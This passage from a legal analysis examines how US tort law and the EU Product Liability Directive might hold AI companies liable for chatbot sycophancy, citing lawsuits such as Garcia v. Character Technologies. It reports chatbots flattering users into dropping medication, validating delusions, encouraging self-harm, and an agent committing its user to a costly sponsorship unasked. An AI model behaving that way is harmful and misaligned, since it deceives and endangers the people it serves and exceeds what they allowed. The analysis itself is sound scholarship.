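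- On November 13, Doe wrote to OpenAI, named him as her stalker, explained how he was using ChatGPT and asked for a permanent ban. A support employee called the report "extremely serious and troubling", and she heard nothing more.

His threats then became more explicit, and police arrested him in January 2026. Doe has not seen his chat logs, so the complaint relies on emails and documents that he sent.

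The weapons label is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a reviewer may have had good reason to think that the automated system had misread a conversation about breathing research. Doe stresses that the account contained a chat titled "Violence list expansion", but that title comes from a screenshot taken around September 25, four weeks after OpenAI restored the account, so it does not show what the reviewer saw. Doe's own email is much stronger evidence. It identified the user, the victim and how the chatbot was contributing, and checking one account would have taken very little effort.

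One of Doe's claims is negligent entrustment, which covers people who hand something dangerous to someone they know is likely to misuse it, such as car keys to a drunk friend. This claim concerns OpenAI's decision to restore the account and leave it active, so it depends less on what the chatbot said than her claim that GPT-4o's design was defective does. It also has less to do with sycophancy, because a company could deal properly with every reported dangerous user and still leave a flattering model in place for everyone else.

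In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) proposes a duty that would cover some of these cases. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his therapists that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and later did. California's Supreme Court held that therapists who recognize, or should recognize, that a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. Twenty-nine states now impose a duty to warn or protect, and 17 more permit therapists to act.

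Lior would extend a narrow version of this duty to AI companies when their systems flag a conversation as dangerous. The company might have to restrict the account or alert the police or an emergency contact. Chatbot companies make weaker promises of confidentiality than therapists do, so a warning would be less of a breach. But even psychiatrists struggle to predict violence, and a company with hundreds of millions of users would report many people who were only venting or writing fiction. Often there would be no identifiable victim to warn. A broad duty could also encourage companies to surveil users, or to stop checking conversations for danger.

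Lior applies the idea to *Gavalas v. Google*, in which a father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to kill himself. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks, but Google never restricted it. If so, Google had repeated flags to act on and did not have to predict the danger from a single ambiguous message.

OpenAI's systems identified worrying conversations by Jesse Van Rootselaar, and the company suspended the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police. In February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On December 7, OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the resulting lawsuits, arguing that, unlike a psychotherapist, it has no "special duty to warn," according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI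 also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times.

The argument about therapists, like OpenAI's similar defense in the Florida State University case, does not rebut a claim that the model itself encouraged violence. The refusals are more relevant to that claim, and the chat logs should show how ChatGPT responded when it did not refuse.

### Emotional and financial harm

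Doe alleges panic attacks, fear and damage to her reputation, but no physical injury. The Volokh Conspiracy's commentary expresses doubt about most of her claims, partly for this reason. It suggests she might have a claim for negligent defamation, but her complaint does not include one.

Ramakrishnan calls such gaps "remedial black holes". Negligence law recognizes a duty to avoid causing emotional distress only in narrow circumstances, such as when someone sees a close relative killed. Makers and sellers of products rarely owe this duty to their customers. In a 2011 New Jersey case, vegetarians who had eaten meat because of a restaurant's mistake could not recover for their distress. The rule on financial loss is similar, so if a model defrauded someone while trying to keep its user's business profitable, its developer would normally owe the victim nothing, even if the developer had been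 careless.

A general duty to avoid emotional or financial harm would go too far. As Ramakrishnan points out, it could make a company liable for retiring a model that users had grown attached to, as some had to GPT-4o. Companies could then be sued for either keeping or removing a harmful model. Ramakrishnan instead proposes a duty to take care not to release models whose behavior would be an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it, such as fraud or the outrageous infliction of distress.

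Ramakrishnan's best precedent is a 2023 decision by New York's highest court. The court allowed a claim against an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee who had defrauded an outsider, even though the loss was purely financial, because the bank knew, or should have known, that this employee might commit fraud. A developer that knows its model deceives people is in a similar position, except that it also made the model.

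Ramakrishnan is also concerned that carelessness will be hard to prove. Plaintiffs need experts to show that a developer was careless, and many of the people who understand these systems have worked for the leading companies, own shares in them or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan would therefore let a jury infer carelessness from the model's behavior alone, much as product liability law already does when a product fails in an obvious way. The jury could draw this inference when a model does something that would be seriously unlawful for a person to do, or when it violates a clear expectation of safety, such as by validating an evidently psychotic user's belief that relatives want to murder him. The company could still persuade the jury that it had been careful.

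### Mild flattery

These remedies work best for shocking replies, but most sycophantic replies are not shocking. Suppose a woman spends four months asking a chatbot about her plan to open a bakery. It calls her pricing thoughtful, her doubts normal and her instincts good. She opens the bakery and loses $60,000. A frank adviser would have told her that the rent alone would make the business fail.

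Any one of those replies could have come from a kind friend. None is fraudulent or outrageous, and it is hard to say what clear expectation of safety they violated. The wider duty would not cover her loss, and the malfunction inference would not apply. Yet if one in 100,000 of the company's 500 million users lost $60,000 this way each year, the losses would total $300 million. Under Hand's formula, the company should spend a good deal to prevent those losses, but under the ordinary rules on financial loss, it would probably owe these users nothing in negligence.

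If mild flattery leads to a physical injury, the ordinary duty of care applies, but carelessness is hard to prove. If the chatbot had told the man on the blood thinner only that he seemed to have thought the decision through, a jury could infer little from that sentence. He would need evidence of a pattern, such as how often the model endorses risky medical decisions compared with similar models.

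Ramakrishnan is wary of judging models by such statistical comparisons. General-purpose models do so many things that there may be no sensible group to compare them with, for instance when an AI assistant running a house causes a fire. Sycophancy is easier to compare, because researchers can send identical messages to many models, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did. A court could extend the malfunction inference to a model whose sycophancy rate was far above its competitors', even if no single reply looked alarming. The company could then try to show that lowering the rate would have made the model worse at something users needed.

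## Does strict liability cover behavior that emerged in training?

The man on the blood thinner may never find out who read the tester's warning or why the manager shipped the model anyway, and he could lose a negligence claim as a result. Those gaps matter less in a product liability claim, which depends on whether the chatbot was defective, not on whether anyone was careless. It also wouldn't matter that nobody chose the flattery, just as a ladder that tips too easily can be defective even though nobody wanted it to tip. The harder questions are whether a chatbot is a product and in what sense flattery is a defect.

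### Is a chatbot a product?

Many states follow a 1960s Restatement rule that makes sellers liable for defective products but never defines "product". Its examples are tangible things, such as cars, water heaters and chairs. A later Restatement also counts other things as products if people distribute and use them in a way that is similar enough to how they distribute and use tangible products.

Courts have usually refused to treat ideas and words as products. In 1991, a federal appeals court applying California law rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The judges distinguished the book from an aeronautical chart, a technical tool whose maker can be strictly liable. They suggested that software that doesn't work as designed might be more like the chart. A chatbot that answers a medical question provides information in words,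 as the book did, but it is also software.

The best-known ruling on a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, alleging that he became addicted to Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional characters. Character Technologies, which makes the app, argued that it was a service. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

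Conway classified several of Garcia's complaints as design complaints: the app did not check ages, offered no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. She classified the characters' statements about sex and suicide as content. But she reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, so the claims could proceed.

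Sycophancy does not fit neatly on either side of that line. The closest comparison is the characters' mannerisms. According to the complaint, the characters stuttered and wrote "Uhm" whatever the topic, and researchers can likewise measure a tendency to agree regardless of which opinion the user holds. However, flattery harms users through what they come to believe, so a defendant could argue that it is an idea. The man's best answer is that he is complaining about a habit, which would have been the same if he had asked about a diet or a lawsuit. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) describes plaintiffs in the OpenAI cases similarly recasting bad outputs as flaws in the system's architecture.

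*Garcia* is a limited precedent. Conway was deciding whether to dismiss the case, so she had to assume the allegations were true. She did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. She applied Florida law, and judges elsewhere need not follow her. She also refused to send the question to an appeals court early, according to the National Law Review. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the ruling. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* discusses what the settlement left undecided. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, had warned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope about how such cases end.

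Rulings on other software are mixed. *Testing The Boundaries Of Product Liability For AI Products* (O'Neill and Damsky, 2025) lists decisions from Kansas and Missouri that treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product, or as something that could be one. But Lyft's app matches riders with drivers and does not give advice about medication. Dechert reports that in February 2025 a federal magistrate judge in California dismissed product claims against YouTube and TikTok, partly because the parents who sued had not clearly identified the product or the defect.

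California's state courts matter most, since the coordinated suits against OpenAI are before one of them. In 2023, the Los Angeles judge overseeing the state's social media cases rejected strict product liability claims but let negligence claims proceed, so the jury that found against Meta and YouTube in March 2026 did so on negligence. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* urges California to extend product liability to platform features, which suggests the courts have not already done so.

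AI companies still contest the point. OpenAI told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, "much less a defective one," in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In a suit by a father whose son killed himself, Google argued that a chatbot's dynamic outputs are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). But a car is a product even though it behaves differently with every driver. Similarly, the man on the blood thinner is complaining about the model, which was the same for everyone, though perhaps nobody else got the reply he did.

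### Is flattery a manufacturing defect?

If a chatbot is a product, the man must show one of three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, as a bottle with a hairline crack does. It has a design defect when the design itself is dangerous. It has a warning defect when the company fails to tell people about a danger. Liability is strictest for manufacturing defects, because the company must pay even if it took all possible care.

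AI companies have published documents that look like intended designs. OpenAI and Anthropic both instruct their models not to be sycophantic, OpenAI in its rules for model behavior and Anthropic in its constitution for Claude. If those documents are the design, every sycophantic reply departs from it, and the man would not need to prove anything about costs, alternatives or what the manager knew.

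A flaw can still be a manufacturing defect when every copy of the model shares it. Jurors can usually recognize a manufacturing defect by comparing the flawed product with sound ones, such as a cracked bottle with intact bottles, and here there are no sound copies. But in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's Supreme Court described a manufacturing defect as a difference from the maker's intended result or from other units of the same product. If a factory uses the wrong alloy in every ladder it makes for a year, all of them have a manufacturing defect.

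A bigger problem is that the published rules are probably not the design. Suppose an engineer wants a bridge that carries 20 tons, and a crew builds it exactly to the drawings, but it collapses under 10. The fault is in the drawings. A chatbot's closest equivalent to drawings is its training recipe, meaning the data, the reward signal and how long to train. The published rules describe the behavior the engineers hope the recipe will produce. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI carried out the training for its April 2025 update as planned and got a model it did not want. If missing a goal were enough to make something a manufacturing defect, almost every design defect would be one too, because hardly any company intends to sell a product that hurts its customers.

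A mistake in carrying out the training recipe, by contrast, could count as a manufacturing defect. In 2019, OpenAI researchers reported that a bug had flipped the sign of the reward in training an early language model. They were asleep while it trained, and by the end the model was producing the kind of text that raters had been told to score lowest. If a similar bug had doubled the weight of thumbs-up ratings in a released chatbot, the resulting flattery would be a good candidate for such a defect.

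In other cases, the published rules are more useful as evidence than as the standard for strict liability. They help show what users were entitled to expect, and that the company thought a less flattering model would still be a good product. Making them the standard would also give companies a reason to publish vaguer rules.

### Was there a safer design?

Courts use two main tests for design defects, and some states combine them. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that Adam Raine's parents rely on this test in their strict liability claim.

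The consumer expectations test works best for shocking replies. California's Supreme Court has limited it to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Jurors don't need an expert to know that a chatbot should not congratulate someone for giving up a blood thinner. Everyday experience helps them less when the complaint is that a chatbot was slightly too agreeable over four months.

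Another weakness is that users' expectations can fall. Once people know that chatbots flatter, a company can argue that ordinary users expect flattery. An industry that had long tolerated the problem would then have a better defense than one that had just discovered it.

Under the risk-utility test, jurors weigh a design's dangers against its usefulness. O'Neill and Damsky list the factors that New York courts consider, including how likely the product is to cause injury, whether a safer design was available, whether the product would still work at a reasonable price, and whether users knew of the danger. In many states, the injured person must identify the safer design. In California, under *Barker*, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. That would help the man considerably, since the company has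 the training records and he does not.

A plaintiff may need an expensive expert and a prototype to prove that a safer design was possible. In AI cases, the company may still have a model that can serve as the prototype, because the previous version was often less sycophantic.

An older version is not necessarily a safer design. In the following invented example, a company compares the injuries it would expect from three options per billion user-weeks.

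| Option | Injuries from flattery | Injuries from wrong medical answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the older version | 2 | 30 | 32 |
| Release the new version | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| Release the new version, but send sensitive conversations to a more careful model | 4 | 16 | 20 |

The older version would probably have prevented the man's stroke, but more people would have been injured overall. Under the later Restatement, an alternative that prevents one injury does not count if it introduces other dangers that are at least as great. The man should therefore use the older version to show that the flattery was avoidable, and argue that the company should have chosen the third option.

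For GPT-4o, the comparison is easiest for HH, the version that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, because its predecessor, GG, was evidently good enough to restore. Showing that GG was itself defective is harder, because OpenAI reportedly kept it for its technical ability. Plaintiffs would do better to argue that OpenAI could have kept GG for coding while sending conversations about suicide or persecution to another model. OpenAI announced such a system in September 2025, so plaintiffs would need evidence that it was feasible in spring 2025.

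Plaintiffs may also be able to use later models as evidence, depending on the court. OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5, for example, scored much better in difficult mental health conversations. Federal rules generally bar plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove a defect, but allow them to show that a fix was feasible if the company denies it. California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the state's version of this rule does not apply to strict product liability claims. Adam Raine's parents, who sued in state court, may therefore be able to show jurors the GPT-5 figures more freely than Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate can in federal court. Neither rule restricts evidence about versions released before the injury.

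O'Neill and Damsky explain that the usual bar on recovering purely financial losses also applies to product claims, so even a clear design defect would not help the woman who lost money on her bakery.

### Can a warning cure a habit that users enjoy?

The cheapest remedy would be a warning in the chat window, such as "This assistant tends to agree with you. Check medical decisions with a doctor." To win a failure-to-warn claim, the man would have to show that such a warning would have changed what he did.

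A notice might have had an effect on Soelberg on his first day. By the third month he would probably have stopped noticing it, while the praise would have been new each time. Cheng and colleagues' experiments also showed that users find the source of such praise especially trustworthy, and a notice has to overcome that trust. Someone with paranoid delusions might think the notice was part of the plot. Soelberg's mother was not using ChatGPT, so a notice on the screen would not have helped her directly.

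Warnings about a chatbot's flattery make more sense when they reach someone other than the user who enjoys it. Garcia says she would have kept her son off the app if she had known about its dangers. Character Technologies' founders objected that she had not alleged that she monitored his technology use or read software warnings. Conway let the claim proceed because she knew of no authority requiring plaintiffs to allege a history of heeding warnings. However, a parent who had ignored similar notices would have a harder time at trial.

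The most effective warning would come when the man says he is giving up his medicine. The chatbot could tell him that stopping suddenly can cause a stroke and that he should call his doctor first. But a chatbot that reliably does this no longer flatters him about that decision, so the company has changed the design.

A general notice could leave users worse off in court. In Florida, a person can lose a warning claim because they knew the risk or never read the label. The later Restatement sensibly provides that a warning does not excuse a company from adopting a reasonable safer design. If a company can reduce flattery at low cost, it should have to do so rather than just add a warning at the bottom of the screen.

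### How strict is strict product liability?

Except for manufacturing defects, strict product liability is less strict than its name suggests. Under the Third Restatement of Torts, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. Jurors applying that rule weigh much the same factors as in a negligence case.

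California's Supreme Court held in 1991 that a manufacturer is strictly liable for failing to warn of a risk only if the risk was known or knowable, given the best scientific knowledge available when it distributed the product. A company whose model developed a behavior that no test at the time could detect would therefore probably defeat a failure-to-warn claim as well as a negligence claim. Sycophancy has been knowable since at least 2023, so this limit would protect few companies in sycophancy cases.

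Some differences remain that could decide a case. O'Neill and Damsky emphasize that jurors consider the product rather than the company's conduct, which helps a plaintiff who cannot find out why a model behaved as it did. California's burden of proof also helps plaintiffs. Product liability can also extend to other companies in the supply chain. Conway allowed claims against Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of Character.AI.

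Ramakrishnan still prefers negligence as the main basis for AI liability, partly because product liability may not cover models a company releases openly or uses only internally. Those gaps matter less for a mass-market chatbot. Ramakrishnan's proposal to let jurors infer carelessness from a model's malfunction would also reduce the advantage that product claims now have over negligence claims.

### Dangerous activities, employees and animals

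Other rules impose liability without proof of carelessness or a defect. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage even if they were careful. Under the Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage.

Flattering chatbots fail both parts of this test. More than a billion people use AI. The fact that only a few firms train these models does not help plaintiffs much, because only a few firms distribute electricity and courts still regard it as common. Care also seems to make a large difference, since sycophancy rates varied widely between models in the comparison by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. Strict liability may suit dangers that nobody yet knows how to control, and the legal scholar Renee Henson has defended it for catastrophic harms from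 AI, but sycophancy is a more ordinary problem.

Vicarious liability is a closer fit. Employers pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and trained them well and had forbidden the conduct in writing. In an English case from 1862, a bus company had ordered its drivers not to race or obstruct rival buses. One driver did so anyway, and the company was liable because he had been doing its work, though badly. By analogy, a rule against sycophancy would not protect a company whose chatbot flattered people while answering their questions.

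An employer is not normally liable when a driver abandons a delivery to visit a friend, which lawyers call a frolic. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) compares this with an AI agent that drifts from its task without checking with anyone, such as a companion chatbot that gradually starts to encourage self-harm. If courts applied the employment rule unchanged, a company would escape liability for the behavior it had done least to authorize. Yao avoids this by combining the frolic rule with strict product liability. Flattery is not a frolic anyway, because the chatbot flatters people in the course of helping them.

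It can also be unclear who the employer is. In another of Yao's cases, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and overnight it committed him to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship. That agent was working for its user, so an employment-style rule might make the user pay other people for its mistakes. But when an AI's harmful behavior is flattery, it usually hurts the user.

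The main objection is that an employer is liable only if the employee did something wrong, and a chatbot owes nobody a duty of care. A court would have to decide what a reasonable chatbot would have told the man. A pharmacist who praised him for listening to his body might have committed a tort, but a friend would not have. Ramakrishnan calls a version of this the "baseline problem". Courts could set the baseline by comparing chatbots with one another, but that would be much the same analysis as in a design case.

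The rule on dangerous animals comes closest to tolerated behavior. Under the Restatement, an animal's owner is strictly liable for physical harm if:

- the owner knew, or had reason to know, that the animal had a dangerous tendency;
- the tendency was abnormal for that kind of animal; and
- the harm resulted from that tendency.

An owner who learns that a dog bites and keeps it must pay for the next bite, even if the owner did not train it to bite and kept it behind a good fence. Applied to chatbots, this rule would let a company experiment without strict liability until it discovered a dangerous habit in its model. After that, the company would have to pay for any harm the habit caused, so it would keep the model only if the benefits seemed worth that cost.

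The rule would not help everyone now suing OpenAI. Adam Raine died in April 2025, before the update that drew public attention to GPT-4o's flattery. Altman complained later that month that recent versions were annoying, but this does not necessarily show that OpenAI knew they were dangerous. The clearest public sign that OpenAI knew of actual harm is Altman's statement in October 2025, which came after the deaths of Alice Carrier and of Soelberg and his mother. Internal records might show that OpenAI knew earlier.

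What counts as abnormal for a chatbot is also unclear. Bad temper is normal for bulls, so it does not trigger the rule. Flattery may likewise be normal for chatbots, since all the leading ones do it to some extent. The rule might therefore cover only models that were much worse than their competitors. A plaintiff would also have to show that the harm came from the tendency the company knew about, so a company that knew its model encouraged dependence might not be strictly liable if the model encouraged violence.

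The most serious problem is that "reason to know" is narrower than "should have known". It covers someone who has the relevant facts and ignores what they imply, but it generally does not require anyone to look for those facts. The company that never tested for flattery would not be liable under this rule, though it could still be negligent. California solved the equivalent problem for dogs with a statute that makes owners liable for bites whether or not they had any warning. A legislature could do the same for particular AI behaviors, but judges are unlikely to reach that result on their own by applying animal liability rules to software.

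### The European directive

The European Union has settled several questions that American courts are still debating. Its Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. An update that substantially changes an older chatbot might bring it under the new rules, but national courts will have to decide when.

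| Issue | EU directive | Usual position in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Software is a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet | Courts disagree |
| Psychological injury | Medically recognized harm to psychological health counts | Claimants without a physical injury often lose |
| Learning after sale | Courts consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety, and the company answers for updates it controls | Courts mostly judge the product as it was when sold |
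| Disclosure | A claimant with a plausible case can get a court order for relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets | Each side can demand a wide range of documents once a suit is under way |
| Proof of a defect | Courts presume a defect if the company withholds evidence it must disclose, breaks a relevant safety rule or sells something that obviously malfunctions | The claimant normally has to prove it, though some states allow an inference from a malfunction |

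Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes. A company could not defend itself by saying that the flattery emerged unexpectedly in training.

The presumptions could matter even more, because they would help someone who has a revealing chat log but cannot explain how training produced the replies. The court must presume a defect or its causal role if the claimant shows that it is likely and the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can then try to prove otherwise. Causation would remain a problem in suicide and psychosis cases, since the claimant must still show that the link is likely.

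In the EU, a product is not defective merely because a better version exists, so the release of a less sycophantic successor would not by itself prove a claimant's case. A company can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defense. The defense is weak for sycophancy because the problem is well documented.

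The directive may not end the argument about content either. Its preamble says that information, such as the contents of e-books and media files, is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that incorrect health advice in an Austrian newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. An AI company might compare its chatbot's medical advice with that column. The comparison seems weak, because the directive expressly covers AI software and the claim would concern how the software behaves, but no court has yet ruled on it.

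The directive does not cover financial losses like the bakery owner's, so Europeans must rely on contract law, consumer law or their own country's rules on fault for those. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The legal importance of what a company knew about its model's flattery will therefore vary between European countries.

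### The AI LEAD Act

A bill in the US Senate would bring American law closer to the directive. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people and attorneys general bring federal product liability claims against their developers. That would settle the deciding question in *Garcia*, whether an AI system is a product. It would do less to make liability strict, since claims about design and warnings would still depend largely on what was reasonable.

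Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, and the bill will lapse if it does not pass before the session ends in January. Durbin is retiring from the Senate, but Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, though mainly because of cyberattacks.

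Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* against writing special statutes for new technologies. In Dickinson's view, legislators act before they understand a technology, large companies influence the rules, and the rules become hard to change, whereas ordinary tort law adapts case by case. The argument has some force against a statute that would fix today's idea of a safe chatbot in law, but less against a rule that software is a product. The European directive applies that rule to all software, and judges would still decide case by case what counts as a defect. Leaving the matter to the courts also takes time. *Garcia* settled before any appeals court could consider it, and if the OpenAI cases settle too, Californians may still not know whether a chatbot is a product.

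## When does knowing about the behavior amount to recklessness?

If the man had a stroke because a company carelessly tolerated its AI's flattery, the company owes him compensation. To win punitive damages as well, he must prove something worse than carelessness, and that usually depends on what particular people at the company knew.

### Recklessness, gross negligence and malice

Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, a person acts recklessly if two conditions hold. First, they know of a risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to anyone in their position. Second, they fail to take a precaution whose burden is so slight relative to the risk that the failure shows indifference.

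The cost condition separates recklessness from an ordinary mistake. In the earlier example, spending $1 million on better instructions for the model would have prevented $20 million in harm. A manager who knew this and refused to spend the money looks indifferent to the harm. If the instructions had cost $18 million, refusing would still have been negligent, but it would look more like poor judgment. Courts have not said how far the harm must exceed the cost of preventing it for a refusal to count as reckless.

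Gross negligence means different things in different states. In California it is a lack of even scant care, or an extreme departure from what a reasonable person would do, and it does not require knowledge of the danger. A company that released a chatbot to 500 million people without any safety testing could be grossly negligent even if it did not know the chatbot was dangerous. Florida's punitive damages statute defines the term more like recklessness, as conduct so careless that it amounts to conscious disregard of other people's safety or indifference to it.

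California's punitive damages statute, Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3294*, requires "clear and convincing evidence" of oppression, fraud or malice. Gross negligence is not enough. Malice covers both an intent to injure and "despicable" conduct in willful and conscious disregard of the safety of others. Oppression is despicable conduct that subjects a person to cruel and unjust hardship in conscious disregard of that person's rights. A plaintiff suing a firm for tolerating flattery by its AI would most likely rely on the conscious-disregard form of malice.

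| Standard | Must someone have known of the danger? | What else must the plaintiff show? | Strength of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross negligence in California | No | An extreme departure from ordinary care | More likely than not |
| Recklessness in the Restatement | Yes, or known facts that made it obvious | A precaution that was cheap relative to the risk | More likely than not |
| Gross negligence in Florida, for punitive damages | Usually, though the statute also mentions indifference | Extreme carelessness | Clear and convincing |
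| Malice in California, without intent to injure | Yes | Despicable conduct | Clear and convincing |

The standard of proof, shown in the last column, can decide a case. If jurors think there is a 60% chance that the manager understood the danger, they could find the manager reckless. But they could not award punitive damages in California, which requires clear and convincing evidence, meaning proof that a fact is highly probable.

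### What does the manager have to know?

The manager in the invented case had read the tester's message about users stopping their medicine, had seen no reports of injuries, and had turned down a cheap fix. Whether that was reckless depends on what the manager must have known for the law to count it as recklessness.

| If the manager must have known that... | Was the manager reckless? |
|---|---|
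| the model flatters people | Yes, because the message reported it |
| flattery injures some users | Probably. The message mentioned no injuries, but anyone can see the danger of praising people for quitting their medicine |
| this release will injure someone | No, because the manager had no estimate of the harm |

The middle version is closest to the Restatement, whose test is about a risk of harm. Knowing only that the model flatters people should not be enough, since a chatbot that overpraises poems is harmless. Requiring certainty that this release will cause injury would be too strict, because someone who knows that an injury is substantially certain already meets the definition of intent.

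The wording of the message therefore matters. Had the tester written only that the model felt "too agreeable", the manager would have known about the behavior but might not have seen the danger. The testers' doubts that OpenAI has disclosed from April 2025 resemble this vaguer message. Altman's statement in October 2025 that GPT-4o was harming some users is much better evidence that he knew of the danger.

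California courts ask whether the defendant was aware of the "probable" dangerous consequences, and the answer can depend on whether the risk is measured for one user or for all of them. At the higher injury rate in the earlier example, the company should expect 10 injuries a week, even though the weekly chance for any one user is 1 in 50 million. Courts in product cases have generally been willing to consider the public as a whole, which seems right, since otherwise a company could escape punishment by spreading a danger across enough people. But probability alone cannot show malice, just as it cannot show that a knife maker intends its customers' cuts. How easily the company could have prevented the harm also has to matter.

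### How does a company know something?

Suppose the tester sent the warning to a team lead, who did nothing with it, and a vice president who had seen only the good results from trial users then approved the launch.

This gap would not help the company much in a negligence case, because the law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their duties, and finding problems was the tester's job. But under FindLaw's text of section 3294, a corporation is liable for punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally guilty of the misconduct, authorized or ratified it, or knowingly employed an unfit person in conscious disregard of others' safety.

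The vice president may well be an officer, but did not know about the warning. The team lead knew, but may be too junior to count as a managing agent. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), California's Supreme Court required a managing agent to have substantial independent authority, such that the person's decisions "ultimately determine corporate policy", as the law firm AALRR (2019) describes the test. Some lower courts had previously counted any supervisor with the power to hire and fire. In *White*, a manager responsible for eight convenience stores qualified.

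A job title alone does not make an employee a managing agent. A trucking company's fleet manager did not qualify because she had no authority to set or change company policy, according to Proskauer's *CRST, Inc. v. Superior Court, 11 Cal. App. 5th 1255 (2017)* (2017). The appellate law firm Horvitz & Levy notes that the policies must be formal and affect a substantial part of the company, and that courts have applied the test inconsistently.

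The test is hard to apply to AI companies. A team lead who adjusts the reward signal can change how a chatbot treats 500 million people without setting any policy for the company's staff. A court might reasonably call the reward signal a policy, since it governs the product's behavior everywhere, but the existing cases mostly concern authority over employees and operations. It would be much easier to argue that the lead set company policy if the lead also wrote the rules for approving launches.

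Suppose the vice president finds the tester's message two weeks after launch, realizes that the team lead ignored it, and endorses the decision. That could count as ratification and make the company liable for the lead's misconduct, including toward people the chatbot had already harmed. But the vice president must actually know about the misconduct, and the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of ratification, as Justia's *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages* explains. Keeping the lead on staff would probably not be enough alone. Horvitz & Levy describe a case in which a court refused to treat Rite Aid's continued employment of a store manager as ratification.

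Someone the chatbot harms in the third week has a simpler argument, because they can point to the vice president's decision to keep the model online after learning of the danger.

**Pooled knowledge.** Suppose a tester knows that a firm's model praises people for quitting medication. Customer support has emails from users who quit and fell ill, and a vice president knows that a fix would cost $1 million. Together, these facts make a strong case for recklessness, but no one person knows all of them.

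In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court approved adding up employees' knowledge in this way. The bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals, and the jury could treat it as knowing the sum of what its employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to extend the idea to wrongs that require a guilty state of mind. In 2010, another federal appeals court rejected it under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, because adding up innocent people's knowledge might put a company at fault when nobody in it did anything wrong.

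In a 2002 punitive damages case about a Ford Bronco that rolled over, a California appeals court held that plaintiffs did not have to identify a particular officer who acted with malice on a particular date, if the evidence clearly implied that people with enough authority had done so. The US Supreme Court later vacated the judgment so that the amount could be reconsidered. The appeals court's approach would help the man if the company had lost its records of who attended a meeting, but not if the records showed that the vice president never learned of the danger.

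**Willful blindness.** The vice president may never have seen the warning because of an instruction to keep complaints about flattery out of launch documents. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated willful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. To be willfully blind, a defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying.

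An order to keep bad news out of the file would meet this test if the vice president already suspected what the news was, but merely failing to ask the testers what they thought would not. Nor is it enough that the other company never tested for flattery. Constructive knowledge can make that company negligent, but to show willful blindness the man would need evidence that somebody strongly suspected the problem and canceled or avoided the test for that reason. Skipping the test because of a deadline is more ambiguous.

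### What did Ford do wrong with the Pinto?

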